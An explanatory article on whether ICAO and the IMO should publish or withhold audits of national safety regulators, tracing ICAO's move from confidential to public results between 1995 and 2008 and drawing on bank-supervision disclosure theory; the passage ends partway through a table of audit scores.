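# Publishing or Withholding the Results of Audits of National Safety Regulators

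## What an audit of a national safety regulator is, and who may read the result

In an oversight audit, an outside body examines how well a government keeps an industry safe. It audits the national safety regulator, the state authority (such as a civil aviation authority or a maritime administration) that licenses, inspects and sanctions companies. The auditors check whether the country has an adequate safety law, enough trained inspectors and a working routine for dealing with the faults those inspectors find, but they do not check aircraft or ships themselves.

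Two United Nations agencies run such audits worldwide. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), in Montreal, has audited states since 1999 through its mandatory Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), in London, started the IMO Member State Audit Scheme (IMSAS) in 2006 as a voluntary scheme and made it mandatory in 2016. Each agency has to decide who may read its auditors' findings. ICAO kept results strictly confidential at first and later put them on a public website. Until it revised its rules in December 2025, the IMO let each audited state decide whether to release its results. The decision is hard because publicity may push a weak regulator to improve, but it may also lead officials to tell the auditors less.

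### Why the auditors examine governments

ICAO writes the technical rules of international flight but cannot force states to follow them. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the agency, ICAO adopts Standards and Recommended Practices, and each member state must turn them into national law and see that pilots, airlines and airports obey. ICAO's *Doc 9734 Part A*, a manual for governments, treats this safety oversight as a duty that states accepted when they signed the Convention. A state that is short of staff may hand some tasks to a regional body or another country. The state remains responsible, however, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024.

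An airline needs a certificate from its home authority to fly abroad, so passengers and foreign governments depend on inspectors they never meet. By the late 1990s, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) knew that many states had not put its safety rules into practice. *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight* (Blumenkron, 2009), a McGill University law thesis, says this led to ICAO's audit programme. ICAO also points to a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s. By January 2025 it had audited 187 of its 193 member states. It says it does not directly audit airlines, airports or other companies.

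Shipping has the same structure, but the state has more roles. A country acts as a flag state towards ships on its own register, as a port state towards foreign ships in its harbours, and as a coastal state in the waters off its coast. *Member State Audit Scheme*, IMO's public description of its audits, explains that governments are examined in all three roles because the treaties on safe and clean shipping bring their full benefit only when every party carries out its obligations.

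### The steps of an audit

An ICAO audit starts when the state signs a memorandum of understanding that obliges it to answer ICAO's requests for information. The state then fills in a questionnaire about its aviation activity on a restricted online system. ICAO uses the answers to set the timing, the length of the visit, and the size and make-up of the team.

The audit team works through standard protocol questions, 790 of them in the edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. Each question tests one part of the oversight system in one of eight areas, such as aircraft operations, airworthiness or accident investigation. The state must prove that it complies. If the team cannot obtain sufficient evidence, ICAO marks the question "not satisfactory" and issues a finding, which is a recorded failure to meet a requirement. An official therefore gains little by staying silent about a missing procedure.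 Silence protects the official better when the paperwork is in order but doesn't match the practice, for example when somebody signed off an inspection that never took place.

The state responds to the findings with a corrective action plan that commits it to specific fixes and deadlines. ICAO closes a finding only after the state has resolved every deficiency in it and ICAO has verified the evidence, either on a follow-up visit or, for matters such as laws and written procedures, from documents sent to headquarters. Between visits, ICAO can send a mandatory information request, and a late or incomplete reply can lead to a finding. IMO audits go through similar stages, from planning to a corrective action plan and the state's comments on its progress. They assess states against the IMO Instruments Implementation Code, which sets out what the treaties require of governments.

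ICAO's protocol questions all relate to eight "critical elements", the parts any working oversight system needs. The percentages below are the average scores ICAO reported for the end of 2024.

1. Primary aviation legislation: a law that covers civil aviation and gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records (78.3%).
2. Specific operating regulations: detailed national rules that put the international standards into effect (74.9%).
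3. State system and functions: an authority with defined duties, enough staff and enough money (72.6%).
4. Qualified technical personnel: minimum qualifications and continuing training for those who do the oversight (63.2%).
5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information: the manuals, equipment and transport that inspectors need (71.7%).
6. Licensing, certification, authorization and approval: proof that people and companies meet the requirements before they operate (74.0%).
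7. Surveillance: planned inspections and audits of those who already hold a licence or certificate (63.1%).
8. Resolution of safety issues: a process, including enforcement, that gets known problems fixed in time (57.1%).

Elements 1 to 5 cover the system a state has established, and elements 6 to 8 cover how the state uses it. The lowest average is for fixing known problems, which suggests that governments find it easier to pass an aviation act than to make an airline correct a fault.

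A state's overall result, its effective implementation score, is the percentage of applicable questions that it passes. A state that passes 450 out of 600 applicable questions scores 75 per cent, regardless of which 150 it fails, so a gap in a procedure for amending regulations can count as much as a gap in surveillance. ICAO has partly addressed this by giving separate scores for elements 6 to 8 and for "priority" questions, which have a large effect on operational safety.

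ICAO also declares a significant safety concern when a state lets someone who does not meet the minimum requirements use a licence or approval, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO cautions that even this warning concerns the government's oversight and does not necessarily mean that a given airline is unsafe.

### What "published" and "confidential" can mean

An agency can release an audit's full report, a summary, a score, an urgent warning, or a digest of lessons that names no state. It can decide separately whether each goes to the audited state alone, to the other governments in the organization (release to member states), or to everyone (release to the public). Much of the dispute about transparency comes from treating these options as a single yes-or-no choice. The arrangements that Blumenkron described for ICAO in 2009, ICAO's current practice with urgent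 warnings, and the IMO's rules before the 2025 revision include five different combinations of document and audience.

| Document | Who receives it | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO full audit report | All member states, through a secure website | Judge the weaknesses in detail |
| ICAO audit results | Anyone, on the public website | Compare states |
| Technical details of an ICAO significant safety concern | The audited state's aviation authority and all member states | Take protective measures at once |
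| IMO full report and corrective action plan | One authorized person per member state, where the audited state allows it | Follow a state's repairs |
| IMO anonymous digest | Member states, by circular letter | Learn from common faults without knowing whose they were |

Timing is a separate choice. A report can be published as soon as the auditors finish, after the state has commented, or after the state has had a fair chance to fix the problems. Delay reduces embarrassment, but it also makes the information less useful to anyone about to board a ship or sign an agreement with the state. The IMO's digest of October 2023, for instance, drew on audits that the agency had completed in 2021 and 2022, which was soon enough to help improve treaties but much too late to serve as a warning.

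A state may consent permanently to the release of its audit reports when it joins a programme, or it may decide after it has seen its own report. A government that decides afterwards knows what the report would disclose, and if it refuses, readers have to guess why the report is missing.

### Candour and reform

One argument for secrecy is that it builds trust between the state and the auditor, which Blumenkron wrote was why ICAO made its first audit results strictly confidential. Officials know things about their own authority that a visiting team could miss, and they may share them more readily if the auditors promise confidentiality. Sovereignty is another argument, because the auditors are judging how a government governs. IMO lists sovereignty among the principles of its scheme, alongside transparency and disclosure. Publishing a bad report could also cost money, because a competitor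 or an unfriendly government could use it as leverage in a dispute that has nothing to do with safety. USOAP's principles forbid such use, but the ban is hard to enforce because a reader can always claim that safety was the motive.

One argument for publication is that secrecy withholds audit results from those who have an interest in them. A government whose citizens fly on a foreign airline, for example, would want to know if the airline's home authority had stopped inspecting it. Publicity may also push a state to act when it has little other reason to. In her thesis, Blumenkron argued that openness gave ICAO's standards a "quasi-enforcement" power, because neither the agency nor its auditors could compel a state to comply. But she thought the benefit depended on a balance between what ICAO disclosed and how others used it.

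Both sides of the debate use the word "candour" loosely. It can mean how fully officials disclose weaknesses to the auditors, or how plainly the auditors write down what they have learned. For example, an official might informally admit to a shortage of inspectors, and the report might say only that staffing "would benefit from further attention". Reform means repairing a weakness, as shown by verified corrective action, and a ministry may fail to do this even when both its officials and the auditors are candid.

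### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model shows how publicity can harm the candour of officials and help reform at the same time. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that an official knows of a weakness and must choose whether to tell the auditors. Telling them brings help worth A, such as training or expert advice, and exposes the authority to publicity that costs R. If the official conceals the weakness, the auditors find it unaided with probability q. The authority then suffers the publicity anyway, plus an extra penalty P for concealment, and gets no help. Disclosure yields A − R, and concealment yields −q(R + P) on average, so disclosure pays when

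A + qP > (1 − q)R.

Suppose A = 2, P = 3 and R = 6. If auditors find nine in ten hidden weaknesses (q = 0.9), the left side is 4.7 and the right side is 0.6, so the official discloses them. If auditors find only one in five (q = 0.2), the left side is 2.6 and the right side is 4.8, so the official doesn't. The two sides are equal at q = 4/9, or about 0.44. If the report stays secret, R falls to zero and the official does better by disclosing at every value of q.

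Suppose repairing the weakness costs the authority 3, even after any help, and is worth only 1 to the authority itself, because most of the benefit goes to travellers. If the audit result stays secret, the authority leaves the weakness alone. If the result is published and a verified repair clears the public record early enough to save 4 of the 6 units lost to publicity, the repair is worth 5 to the authority. That exceeds the cost of 3, so the authority carries it out.

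If there are a hundred such weaknesses and the auditors are weak (q = 0.2), secrecy gives the auditors a complete list but leads to no repairs. Publication gives them a list of only twenty, but the authority repairs all twenty. With strong auditors (q = 0.9), both policies give a complete list, but publication leads to a hundred repairs and secrecy to none. An agency that judged its policy only by the frankness of officials would therefore choose secrecy when its auditors were weak, and lose twenty repairs. When its auditors were strong, it would see no difference between the policies.

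Raising the penalty P could make the official speak, but at q = 0.2 it would have to rise from 3 to more than 14. An international agency can record a further finding against a government that conceals something, but it cannot fine the government or dismiss the official. Better detection looks more attainable, through standard questions, demands for documents and interviews with inspectors as well as their managers.

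Another option is to set a release date and spare the authority all publicity if it repairs the weakness before then. Disclosure and repair then leave the authority with a net loss of 2, which the help exactly offsets, while concealment still carries a risk of being caught. The official therefore does better to disclose the weakness at any q above zero, and the authority repairs it. This works only if the authority can repair the weakness quickly and the auditors can verify the repair. Rewriting a procedure might qualify, but recruiting and training inspectors would probably take longer than any reasonable deadline, and travellers would not know about the weakness in the meantime.

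### Prescott's argument from bank supervision

The formal version of the argument from candour comes from banking. American supervisors examine every bank regularly and grade it from one (best) to five, and the bank may not reveal the report without their permission. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argued that disclosure makes the information more expensive for supervisors to collect. He was answering the objection that investors would find the results useful and that duplicating the work is expensive.

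*The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) sets out the reasoning in words. A supervisor cannot see everything inside a bank and depends partly on what the bank provides. Bad news already harms the bank when it reaches the supervisor, who may demand changes. If the supervisor publishes it, the bank also faces the market's reaction. A healthy bank does not mind this, but a troubled bank becomes reluctant to share information exactly when the supervisor most needs it. The supervisor must then accept poorer information or spend more to find out. In the illustration above, publication raises R, and the supervisor must either accept the bank's silence or pay for a higher q.

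Prescott also rejected the compromise of letting each bank decide. If banks can publish their grades but cannot forge them, the best banks will publish so as not to look average. Readers will then think less of the banks that stay silent, which gives the best of those a reason to publish too, and so on until only the weakest are left. Voluntary release thus becomes the same as compulsory release, and a supervisor who wants secrecy has to forbid banks from disclosing their grades. If that reasoning held for governments, nearly every state's report should have become public under the IMO's old rule of consent. It might not hold if few readers noticed which states had kept quiet, or if keeping quiet did a government no harm.

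Several of Prescott's assumptions matter for an audit of regulators. He assumed that banks have a motive to deceive the supervisor even under secrecy, so the supervisor must punish any deception it discovers. He also left out any public benefit from disclosure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) objected to this, and argued that where such benefits exist, the remedy is to publish and to raise the penalties for untruthful reporting. Brookings' *The Curse of Confidential Supervisory Information* likewise held that American supervisors could relax secrecy without greatly harming their deliberations with banks. Leaving out the public benefit is a serious omission for aviation, where audits are done partly to warn other governments. But heavier penalties would not work well there, because nobody could impose them on a state.

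Prescott's supervisor also intervenes in secret. Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, changed that assumption, and with it the conclusion. In his model investors can see when a supervisor orders a bank to raise capital, even if the examination itself stays confidential. The supervisor cannot punish lies severely, so a weak bank will confess only in return for some leniency. Write m for the chance that the supervisor's own check uncovers the truth, *p*<sub>h</sub> for the chance that a bank claiming to be strong escapes a demand for capital, and *p*<sub>l</sub> for the same chance when a bank admits to being weak. Confession requires

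*p*<sub>l</sub> ≥ (1 − m)*p*<sub>h</sub>.

If a weak bank that claims to be strong always escapes action unless the supervisor's check catches it, and the check works one time in four, the supervisor has to let off at least three in four of the banks that admit weakness to get them to confess under secrecy. In Berlin's model, publication means that the supervisor must spend more on monitoring and makes some banks hold more capital than they need. But publication still tends to be the better policy when the supervisor's own model is inaccurate, because secrecy then requires too much leniency.

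This result is a problem for anyone who defends confidential audits on the ground that visiting teams see little. In the illustration above, publicity would silence officials because detection was weak. Berlin's model is consistent with that, but it also implies that officials' frankness may not be worth what auditors give up to get it. The equivalent in aviation would be an auditor whom officials tell everything, but who does not press for repairs or alert other states for fear that they would stop talking.

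Whether to publish also depends on the purpose of the examination. Prescott and Slivinski defended secrecy for the annual bank examination but favoured publishing the 2009 stress test, which asked whether the 19 largest American banks could survive a further severe shock. The government ran that test to restore confidence, which unpublished results could not have done. An oversight audit serves two purposes. It diagnoses an authority's weaknesses for the authority's own use, which is a reason for confidentiality, but it also tells other states whether they can rely on that authority's certificates, which is a reason to publish. A natural response is to give the working papers only to the audited state and publish the conclusions.

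Publicity can also distort the reform it is meant to encourage. In *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, Goldstein and Sapra (2013) supported publication on balance but warned that detailed disclosure may lead managers to take short-sighted steps to pass. A government that wants a better ICAO score could likewise start with the questions that are easiest to satisfy, which may well be questions about documents.

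The same authors noted that publication also affects the examiners. A supervisor who publishes has to answer for the quality of the test and for what happens to the banks that fail it. This matters for the auditors' candour, which Prescott's argument does not cover. ICAO and the IMO answer to the governments they audit, and a team may soften a sentence that a minister will see in a newspaper. It may also take more care over a favourable verdict that the public could hold against it after a crash. Theory alone cannot show which pressure is stronger. Prescott and Slivinski, who recognized that supervisors have incentives of their own, suggested auditing the supervisor after a bank failure. For aviation, that would mean comparing the last oversight report with the accident investigation, and checking whether the auditors had missed the weakness, or had known about it and avoided saying so.

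## How ICAO's aviation safety audits went from confidential to public, 1995 to 2008

ICAO began to assess national regulators in 1995, four years before USOAP existed. States took part voluntarily, and ICAO kept the results strictly confidential. By July 2008, every audited state had agreed to make at least part of its results public. ICAO had first let governments read about one another's results, and later the public. A large group of members resisted both moves.

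### Compulsory audits and a vague promise, 1997 and 1998

The directors general of civil aviation, who head the national aviation authorities, met in 1997. They recommended a stronger programme, with regular, mandatory audits of every member state, according to *The Status of Safety Oversight* (2006), a paper by ICAO's secretariat. They also wanted ICAO's summary reports to include more information, so that other governments could form an opinion of the audited state. Blumenkron notes that they wanted the state to have a reasonable time to fix its problems before ICAO shared this information.

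These recommendations were not binding. The decision was up to the 1998 ICAO Assembly, where every member state had a seat, and three groups of states sent it papers on the subject. Thirty-seven European states, writing through the European Civil Aviation Conference, asked for "universal and transparent assessments" and timely publication of the summaries. Canada, Mexico and the United States, joined by Bolivia, wanted summaries detailed enough for one government to judge another's oversight. A country that received flights from a deficient state could then open talks with it or act promptly to protect its own airspace. Fifty-three African states also wanted systematic, mandatory audits, with technical help for states that needed it, but they held that the findings were confidential and said nothing about sharing them.

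The Assembly adopted Resolution A32-11 by consensus. The resolution created USOAP from 1 January 1999, called for "greater transparency and increased disclosure" in the release of results, and urged states to use those results for safety purposes only. Blumenkron takes the consensus as a sign that members were thinking along the same lines, but the papers suggest otherwise, since by her own count 41 states had favoured release and 53 apparently had not. The wording was probably acceptable to everyone because it did not specify what would be released, to whom or when. "Transparency" could also be read narrowly. As late as 2006, ICAO's audit manual described the process as open to "all concerned parties", and Blumenkron points out that under the memorandum each state signed, those parties were the audited state and ICAO.

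### Summaries behind a password, 1999 to 2002

Auditors made their first visits in March 1999. They looked only at personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness, which ICAO considered the most "exportable" activities. A badly trained pilot or a badly maintained aircraft can end up in any country. The first cycle of audits ran until 2004 and covered 181 member states.

The Council, the elected body that governs ICAO between Assemblies, had to work out what the promise of 1998 meant. It started cautiously, putting an analysis of the findings, by region and worldwide, on a web page that required a password. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a technical body, still worried about confidentiality, and ICAO added several levels of protection. A paper before the Assembly of 2001 proposed that ICAO publish a non-confidential summary of every audit. The Assembly passed no resolution on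 that proposal and asked only for accounts from states that had fixed major deficiencies.

The Council went ahead anyway, and during 2002 ICAO opened a page on its secure network where member governments and ICAO's own offices could read all the summary reports it had published from audits and follow-up visits. Rosenkrans (2007) reports in *Leading a Quest for Transparency* that governments also received summaries by letter in this period. Anyone else depended on a state to disclose its own audit, as Australia did when it put its entire confidential report from 1999 on a government website.

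According to Blumenkron, the legal scholar Michael Milde doubted that the Council's decision to display audit information legally bound ICAO's other members, because the 33 states then on the Council made up less than 18 per cent of the membership. Blumenkron replies that some groups, such as the Nordic or the Maghreb states, have agreed to take turns in a Council seat. If every state in such a group counts as represented, the Council represented just over half of ICAO's members, and its decision was unanimous.

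That is a better answer to the complaint about a small minority than to the legal question. A state waiting for its turn has no vote in the Council. It does have one in the Assembly, but the Assembly had just passed over the proposal. On the other hand, the 1998 resolution required more disclosure without specifying how much, so somebody had to decide the amount. The legal doubt mattered less later, because the Assembly made the next major decision and ICAO then sought each state's consent before releasing anything to the public.

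### Full reports for other governments, 2004

Confidentiality lost support largely because some states were not fixing the problems that audits had found. By the end of July 2004, ICAO had made 153 follow-up visits, and it judged that 36 audited states had made too little progress on their corrective action plans. In response, France's representative on the Council proposed that ICAO publish audit reports in full and that the Council invoke its duty under Article 54(j) of the Chicago Convention to report states that failed to comply.

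The French case drew on Article 33 of the same treaty, which requires a state to accept the aircraft certificates and crew licences that another state issues if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. If they fall short, the duty lapses, and a government may restrict access to its airspace. France had already taken measures against foreign operators on safety grounds. A government can hardly tell whether the duty applies unless it knows how the other state's regulator works, and ICAO's auditors had that information. This is a strong argument for releasing audit results to member states, which have to decide whether to accept the certificates, but a much weaker one for releasing them to the public, because passengers make no such decision. Eighteen other Council members spoke in favour of greater transparency, including Cameroon, Mauritius and Nigeria, so African governments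 no longer all took the position they had taken in 1998.

The Assembly agreed by consensus later that year. Resolution A35-6 directed ICAO's Secretary General to make final audit reports available to all member states through the secure website, along with relevant material from the agency's database of findings. Each report contained the findings and recommendations, the state's corrective action plan and comments, and the auditors' opinion of the plan. Resolution A35-7 urged states to share critical safety information and told the Council to develop a procedure under Article 54(j). Only two papers had addressed disclosure, one from the European states and one from the United States and Canada, and both supported it.

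The public still saw nothing. In November 2004, Rosenkrans reports, the Air Navigation Commission rejected a proposal to name the 36 lagging states publicly.

### A procedure for states that do not cooperate, 2005

Article 54(j) obliges the Council to tell member states about any infraction of the Convention and any failure to carry out the Council's recommendations. On 13 June 2005, the Council unanimously approved a procedure for using the article. The secretariat had worked from three hypothetical cases. In two of them, ICAO would help the country without reporting it. One was a poor country with persistently bad results but little air traffic, all of it essential to the economy, and the other was a country that struggled to manage its air navigation facilities.

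The third was a country with severe and lasting failures, whose airlines were doing more than its regulator could plausibly supervise. It might never have let the auditors in. ICAO would first try to learn more, for instance by asking for the country's aircraft register or sending a special mission, and would offer this country help as well. If the country would not or could not take part, the case would go to the Council.

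The secretariat also listed eight signs of risk. Four were failures to take part: staying out of the audit process, leaving the questionnaire incomplete, missing the on-site visit, and not submitting an acceptable corrective action plan. The procedure was therefore aimed more at governments that would not engage than at weak regulators. The other four signs were uncorrected deficiencies, more aviation activity than the state could oversee, kinds of activity it was not equipped to oversee, and a poor record of accidents and incidents.

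Even those governments had several chances to avoid exposure. France's representative, who had asked for the procedure, wanted it only as a last resort and described the order of events:

1. The secretariat discusses the problem with the state.
2. If the state does not address it, the Council takes over the discussion.
3. The Council hears the state's explanation and issues a recommendation or decision.
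4. If the state does not act on it, the Council examines the case again with the state present.
5. The Council informs all member states.

ICAO wrote to every government about the procedure on 12 August 2005. It sent individual letters to those that had submitted no corrective action plan or that it had been unable to revisit. Assad Kotaite, the president of the Council, told the aviation journalist David Learmount that greater transparency should encourage states to take corrective measures together. According to Learmount, Kotaite had always promised that the programme would gradually become more public. This procedure disclosed information only to governments, however, and the Council did not consider its first case until 2008, in closed session.

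### The conference of March 2006

Six major accidents in August and September 2005 killed more people than all the accidents of 2004. In *No Room for Complacency*, Kotaite (2006) wrote that the 2005 accidents led him to propose another conference of directors general, because weaknesses ICAO's auditors had been finding since 1999 remained.

The secretariat's status paper for the conference named seven states that ICAO had been unable to audit, mainly for security reasons, seven that had submitted no corrective action plan, and eight that had submitted one but that ICAO had not managed to revisit. It also reported that auditors visiting other states had come across aircraft and crews with documents from some of the unaudited states. Informal talks with crew members suggested that the licences and certificates were being posted from a mailbox in a third country.

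The secretariat now proposed to open the final reports to the industry and the public. In a joint paper that Austria presented, the European states pressed for all member states to have the reports and for the Council to use its reporting powers. Canada's transport minister told the delegates that his government had already authorized ICAO to release its audit of Canada. The 53 African states had changed their position since 1998 and now supported sharing, but only with other governments and through the secure website. They also encouraged each state to pass relevant information to its own public. This was roughly the arrangement the Assembly had adopted in 2004. Twenty-one Latin American and Caribbean states feared that others would misuse the information and asked ICAO to watch for misuse.

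ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Conference on a Global Strategy* (2006), the official report of the meeting, records full support for sharing audit results between states but disagreement about releasing them to the public. Several delegates thought that people would misread the results, and one warned that reports from the first cycle could be out of date and therefore misleading. Another expected trouble with travel advisories, insurance and unfair competition. Others argued that openness would build public confidence and the mutual trust that states need to recognize each other's certificates. Some opposed any delay, arguing that publicity often helped poor states obtain assistance and money.

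Six African states, Panama and Cuba spoke against publication because they feared it would harm their airlines or tourist trade. After a break for informal talks, Kotaite offered a two-year grace period as a compromise. Within half an hour, states that had opposed publication were supporting it, in what FlightGlobal called a dramatic turnaround. Many of them also asked for resources to carry out the improvements. The World Bank and the European Commission then said that support would go only to states that signed up.

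The official report gives a milder account. It records general support for the compromise, though some delegates were still uncomfortable with release to the public. In this version, the World Bank's observer said only that transparency was a key factor in investment decisions. The two accounts differ on how blunt the offer was, but money was plainly a factor. A government that needed help fixing safety deficiencies had a reason to sign even if it disliked publicity.

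William Voss, who headed ICAO's Air Navigation Bureau, gave doubters a different argument for publishing audit results. "Our current system hides the heroes," he told FlightGlobal, citing Tanzania and Cape Verde, which he said had improved massively for very little money. Because the results were confidential, those countries' citizens and foreign customers had no way of knowing about the improvement.

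### How consent worked

Before its audit, each state had signed a memorandum with ICAO, which in the first cycle made the full report confidential. ICAO therefore needed consent from each state's director general to publish. The conference urged the directors general to give it as soon as possible, and by 23 March 2008 at the latest, and attached three further terms to the request.

The first was a period of up to two years in which, according to the official report, states could give ICAO updated information. FlightGlobal understood the period as a chance to bring national oversight up to the required minimum. The conference's conclusions said that some states needed time to "update their systems", which fits either reading. Under both, the 1997 idea of giving states time had returned, now with a deadline. Unlike in the earlier illustration, however, a state that fixed its problems promptly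 could still face publicity, because the old result could appear unless a newer audit had replaced it.

A state could also post comments beside its result describing what it had done since the audit. Sixteen did so in the autumn of 2006. China reported that its aviation authority had increased its technical staff from 448 in 2001 to 966, and Switzerland reported that it had completely reorganized its aviation office. ICAO did not verify such claims until its auditors next visited, so they appeared on the website unchecked.

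Lastly, after the deadline, ICAO would issue a press release naming the states that had refused and post the list on its public website.

The Council endorsed the conference's declaration later in 2006 and changed the memorandum for new audits. The new version allowed ICAO to publish a chart of how far the state had put the eight critical elements into practice. A state signed the memorandum months before the auditors arrived, so it now agreed to publication of the chart without knowing what it would show. It could still decide after the audit whether to let ICAO publish the report too.

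The Council also approved a faster procedure for significant safety concerns, ICAO's warnings about imminent risk. ICAO had to notify the state officially within fifteen days of the end of the visit and ask for corrective action by a set date. If the state did not resolve the problem, ICAO would warn all other governments through the secure website, which the public could not see.

Delegates had also argued over whether ICAO should sort its findings into categories. Some objected that members had created the audit programme in response to countries that graded others, as the United States did with its own list. The conference asked the Council for a way to evaluate each state "without categorizing or classifying States". The chart met this request in that it gave no grade, but it showed the state's position on each element beside the world average, so readers could still rank countries by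 comparing their charts.

### Counting the consents

ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006), the news release issued when the conference closed, reported about 70 consents, nearly three times as many as on the opening day. The later figures come from the trade press and from two 2008 ICAO announcements that Blumenkron cites.

| Date | States that had consented | Source |
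|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2006, as the conference opened | 24 | FlightGlobal |
| 22 March 2006, at its close | About 70 | ICAO |
| End of 2006 | 87 of 189 | Rosenkrans |
| 28 March 2008 | All but six | Blumenkron |
| 16 July 2008 | All audited states | Blumenkron |

The six states that ICAO named in March 2008 for not agreeing to the release of their audit results were Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe. All of them agreed within four months.

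Other published figures mostly agree with these. FlightGlobal reported that about 50 of the 124 states present would consent by the end of the conference, an estimate Voss made while the meeting was still under way. ICAO put attendance at 153 states. The same article counted the two years from 27 March, but the declaration says 23 March. FlightGlobal's *ICAO publishes safety 'white-list' of aviation states* put the number of consents at more than 140 out of 190, a figure that dates from some time between the end of 2006 and the deadline.

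Flight International reported that 188 of 190 states had agreed to publication and that six had immediate safety concerns. The figure of 188 would fit the period between the two announcements of 2008, when some of the states named had already consented. The six states with safety concerns are a separate list from the six that refused. At the end of April 2008, ICAO's Secretary General told the Council that six states had unresolved significant safety concerns. ICAO did not publish their names, so outsiders could not tell whether the two lists overlapped.

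"All audited states" is also narrower than it sounds. By July 2008 ICAO had not yet audited Afghanistan, Burundi, Iraq or Somalia. A state also counted as having consented if it released its result from either the first or second audit cycle, and Blumenkron observes that governments generally chose the result that made them look better.

The timing of the consents suggests that pressure worked and that few governments were in a hurry to publish for its own sake. About 46 states consented during the three days in Montreal, with the compromise and the talk of funding. Another 17 did so in the following nine months, when nothing was at stake. About ninety more signed between the end of 2006 and the deadline, when ICAO was due to publish the names of states that had not. Some may have been waiting for a better result from a second audit, so the threat of being named may not explain all of these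 consents.

### What the public received

At first, the amount of information on ICAO's public website varied by state. Of the 87 states that had consented by the end of 2006, 70 had posted at least an executive summary of one or two pages. The other 17 had agreed only to the release of results from the second cycle. The site had summary reports of audits for 35 states and of follow-up visits for 26, and graphs of the shortcomings in 64. The graphs gave percentages to two decimal places, which made them look more exact than they were. ICAO warned that the graphs from follow-up visits showed only progress on its earlier recommendations and did not assess the whole system.

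From the second cycle on, the minimum disclosure was a one-page chart. It rated the state from 1 ("not implemented") to 10 ("fully implemented") on each critical element and also showed the global average. A state could add a final report. AeroSafety World (2008) examined the site in mid-July 2008 and found results from the current cycle for 28 states. Fourteen had posted only the chart, and 14 had posted the chart and a report. Another 47 had agreed to release only the chart, once it was ready. The published reports were abridged versions of the confidential ones that governments could read.

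The reports contained far more information than the charts. They averaged 152 pages, and Indonesia's ran to 272. Indonesia's report said that its audit in February 2007 found it lacked 45.05 per cent of what it needed for effective oversight, compared with an average of 40.31 per cent for the 66 states audited so far. The reports also described specific problems, such as too few staff for effective oversight in Italy, Norway and Sudan, and fines too low to deter anyone in Ethiopia. The charts gave no overall figure. They could show that surveillance was weak, but not why or what the government meant to do about it.

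Some states made surprising choices between the fuller report and the chart. Indonesia published everything it could despite below-average results, though Blumenkron suggests that some states published the report because they had done well. Sudan, Jordan, and Trinidad and Tobago, which had released nothing from the first cycle, also posted reports. France chose only the chart, although it had proposed in 2004 that ICAO publish reports in full. Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also chose only the chart, as did Sierra Leone and Kazakhstan, two of the six states that had held out until the spring.

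Prescott's prediction that voluntary disclosure turns into general disclosure therefore came true for the chart, which governments had a deadline, a public list of refusers and the prospect of aid to encourage them to release. Without these incentives, it had not come true for the report. A government that posted only its chart attracted no particular suspicion, because many respected governments did the same.

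ICAO later described the settlement loosely in a working paper, writing that all states had agreed to release "all or parts" of their results to the public. The public website still gives results by country, now as percentage scores for effective implementation instead of marks on a ten-point scale.

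## What changed after ICAO published: participation, corrective action and candour

Blumenkron concluded in 2009 that transparency had made states comply better with ICAO's standards, especially states that had previously lacked the political will. She cited wider participation in the audits, better results and fewer fatal accidents. She also conceded that transparency could not be treated as an isolated cause, because it was only one part of a system that included technical help and cooperation between states. She uses "transparency" to cover every step from the first password-protected web page to the public charts of 2008, so much of her evidence concerns disclosure between governments, before the public could see any results.

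### The states that had dropped out of the audits

Blumenkron found that the total number of unaudited and unrevisited states had fallen from 26, on the list ICAO gave the March 2006 conference, to nine by 21 July 2008.

| Problem left over from the first cycle | March 2006 | July 2008 | Still listed in July 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not audited | 7 | 4 | Afghanistan, Burundi, Iraq, Somalia |
| No corrective action plan | 7 | 1 | Micronesia |
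| Plan submitted, but no follow-up visit | 8 | 4 | Chad, Congo, Eritrea, Kiribati |
| No follow-up visit for other reasons | 4 | 0 | None |
| Total | 26 | 9 | |

Blumenkron called this an enormous improvement. However, ICAO had audited only 15 of the 17 states that no longer appeared in the table. It had scheduled but not yet carried out audits of the other two, the Marshall Islands for September 2008 and Sao Tome and Principe for October. The nine states still in the table also had audits scheduled, but for 2010, so whether a state counted as improved depended partly on when ICAO had scheduled its audit.

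Publicity can explain little in seven of the 15 cases. Auditors had stayed away from Liberia, Sierra Leone and Solomon Islands mainly because of security problems. ICAO had thought a second visit to Andorra and San Marino unnecessary, had failed to reach the Democratic Republic of the Congo for operational reasons, and had agreed to visit Israel later. The other eight states had sent no plan, or had stalled after sending one, and then let the auditors in: the Central African Republic, Djibouti, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Libya, Nauru, Rwanda and Swaziland.

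Blumenkron notes that Equatorial Guinea and Guinea-Bissau sent ICAO a plan and that Djibouti and Swaziland asked for help. For the other four, she gives only the audit date. ICAO would have sought to audit them anyway, because its second cycle, which began in 2005, was meant to cover every member. A new audit also removed a state from the table, whether or not the state had produced the plan it owed from the first cycle.

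The dates make it even harder to attribute the changes to public release. ICAO's report to the 2004 Assembly named eight states that had not submitted corrective action plans, and more than a year later seven of them still had not. The later audits all came after both the Council's August 2005 letters to uncooperative states and the March 2006 conference, so the table cannot separate the effects of exposure to the Council and to the public. Sierra Leone admitted auditors in May 2006 and Swaziland in July 2007, but by March 2008 neither had agreed to release any results to the public.

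### Scores before and after publication

ICAO used to report what percentage of an oversight system a state lacked. Subtracting that percentage from 100 gives a rough equivalent of today's effective implementation score.

| Audits | States | Average implementation | What the audits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audits, 1999–2004 | 181 | 67.4% | Licensing, operations, airworthiness |
| Follow-up visits, 2001–2004 | 162 | 82.5% | The same three subjects |
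| Second cycle, to April 2008 | 90 | 58.4% | All safety-related annexes to the Convention |
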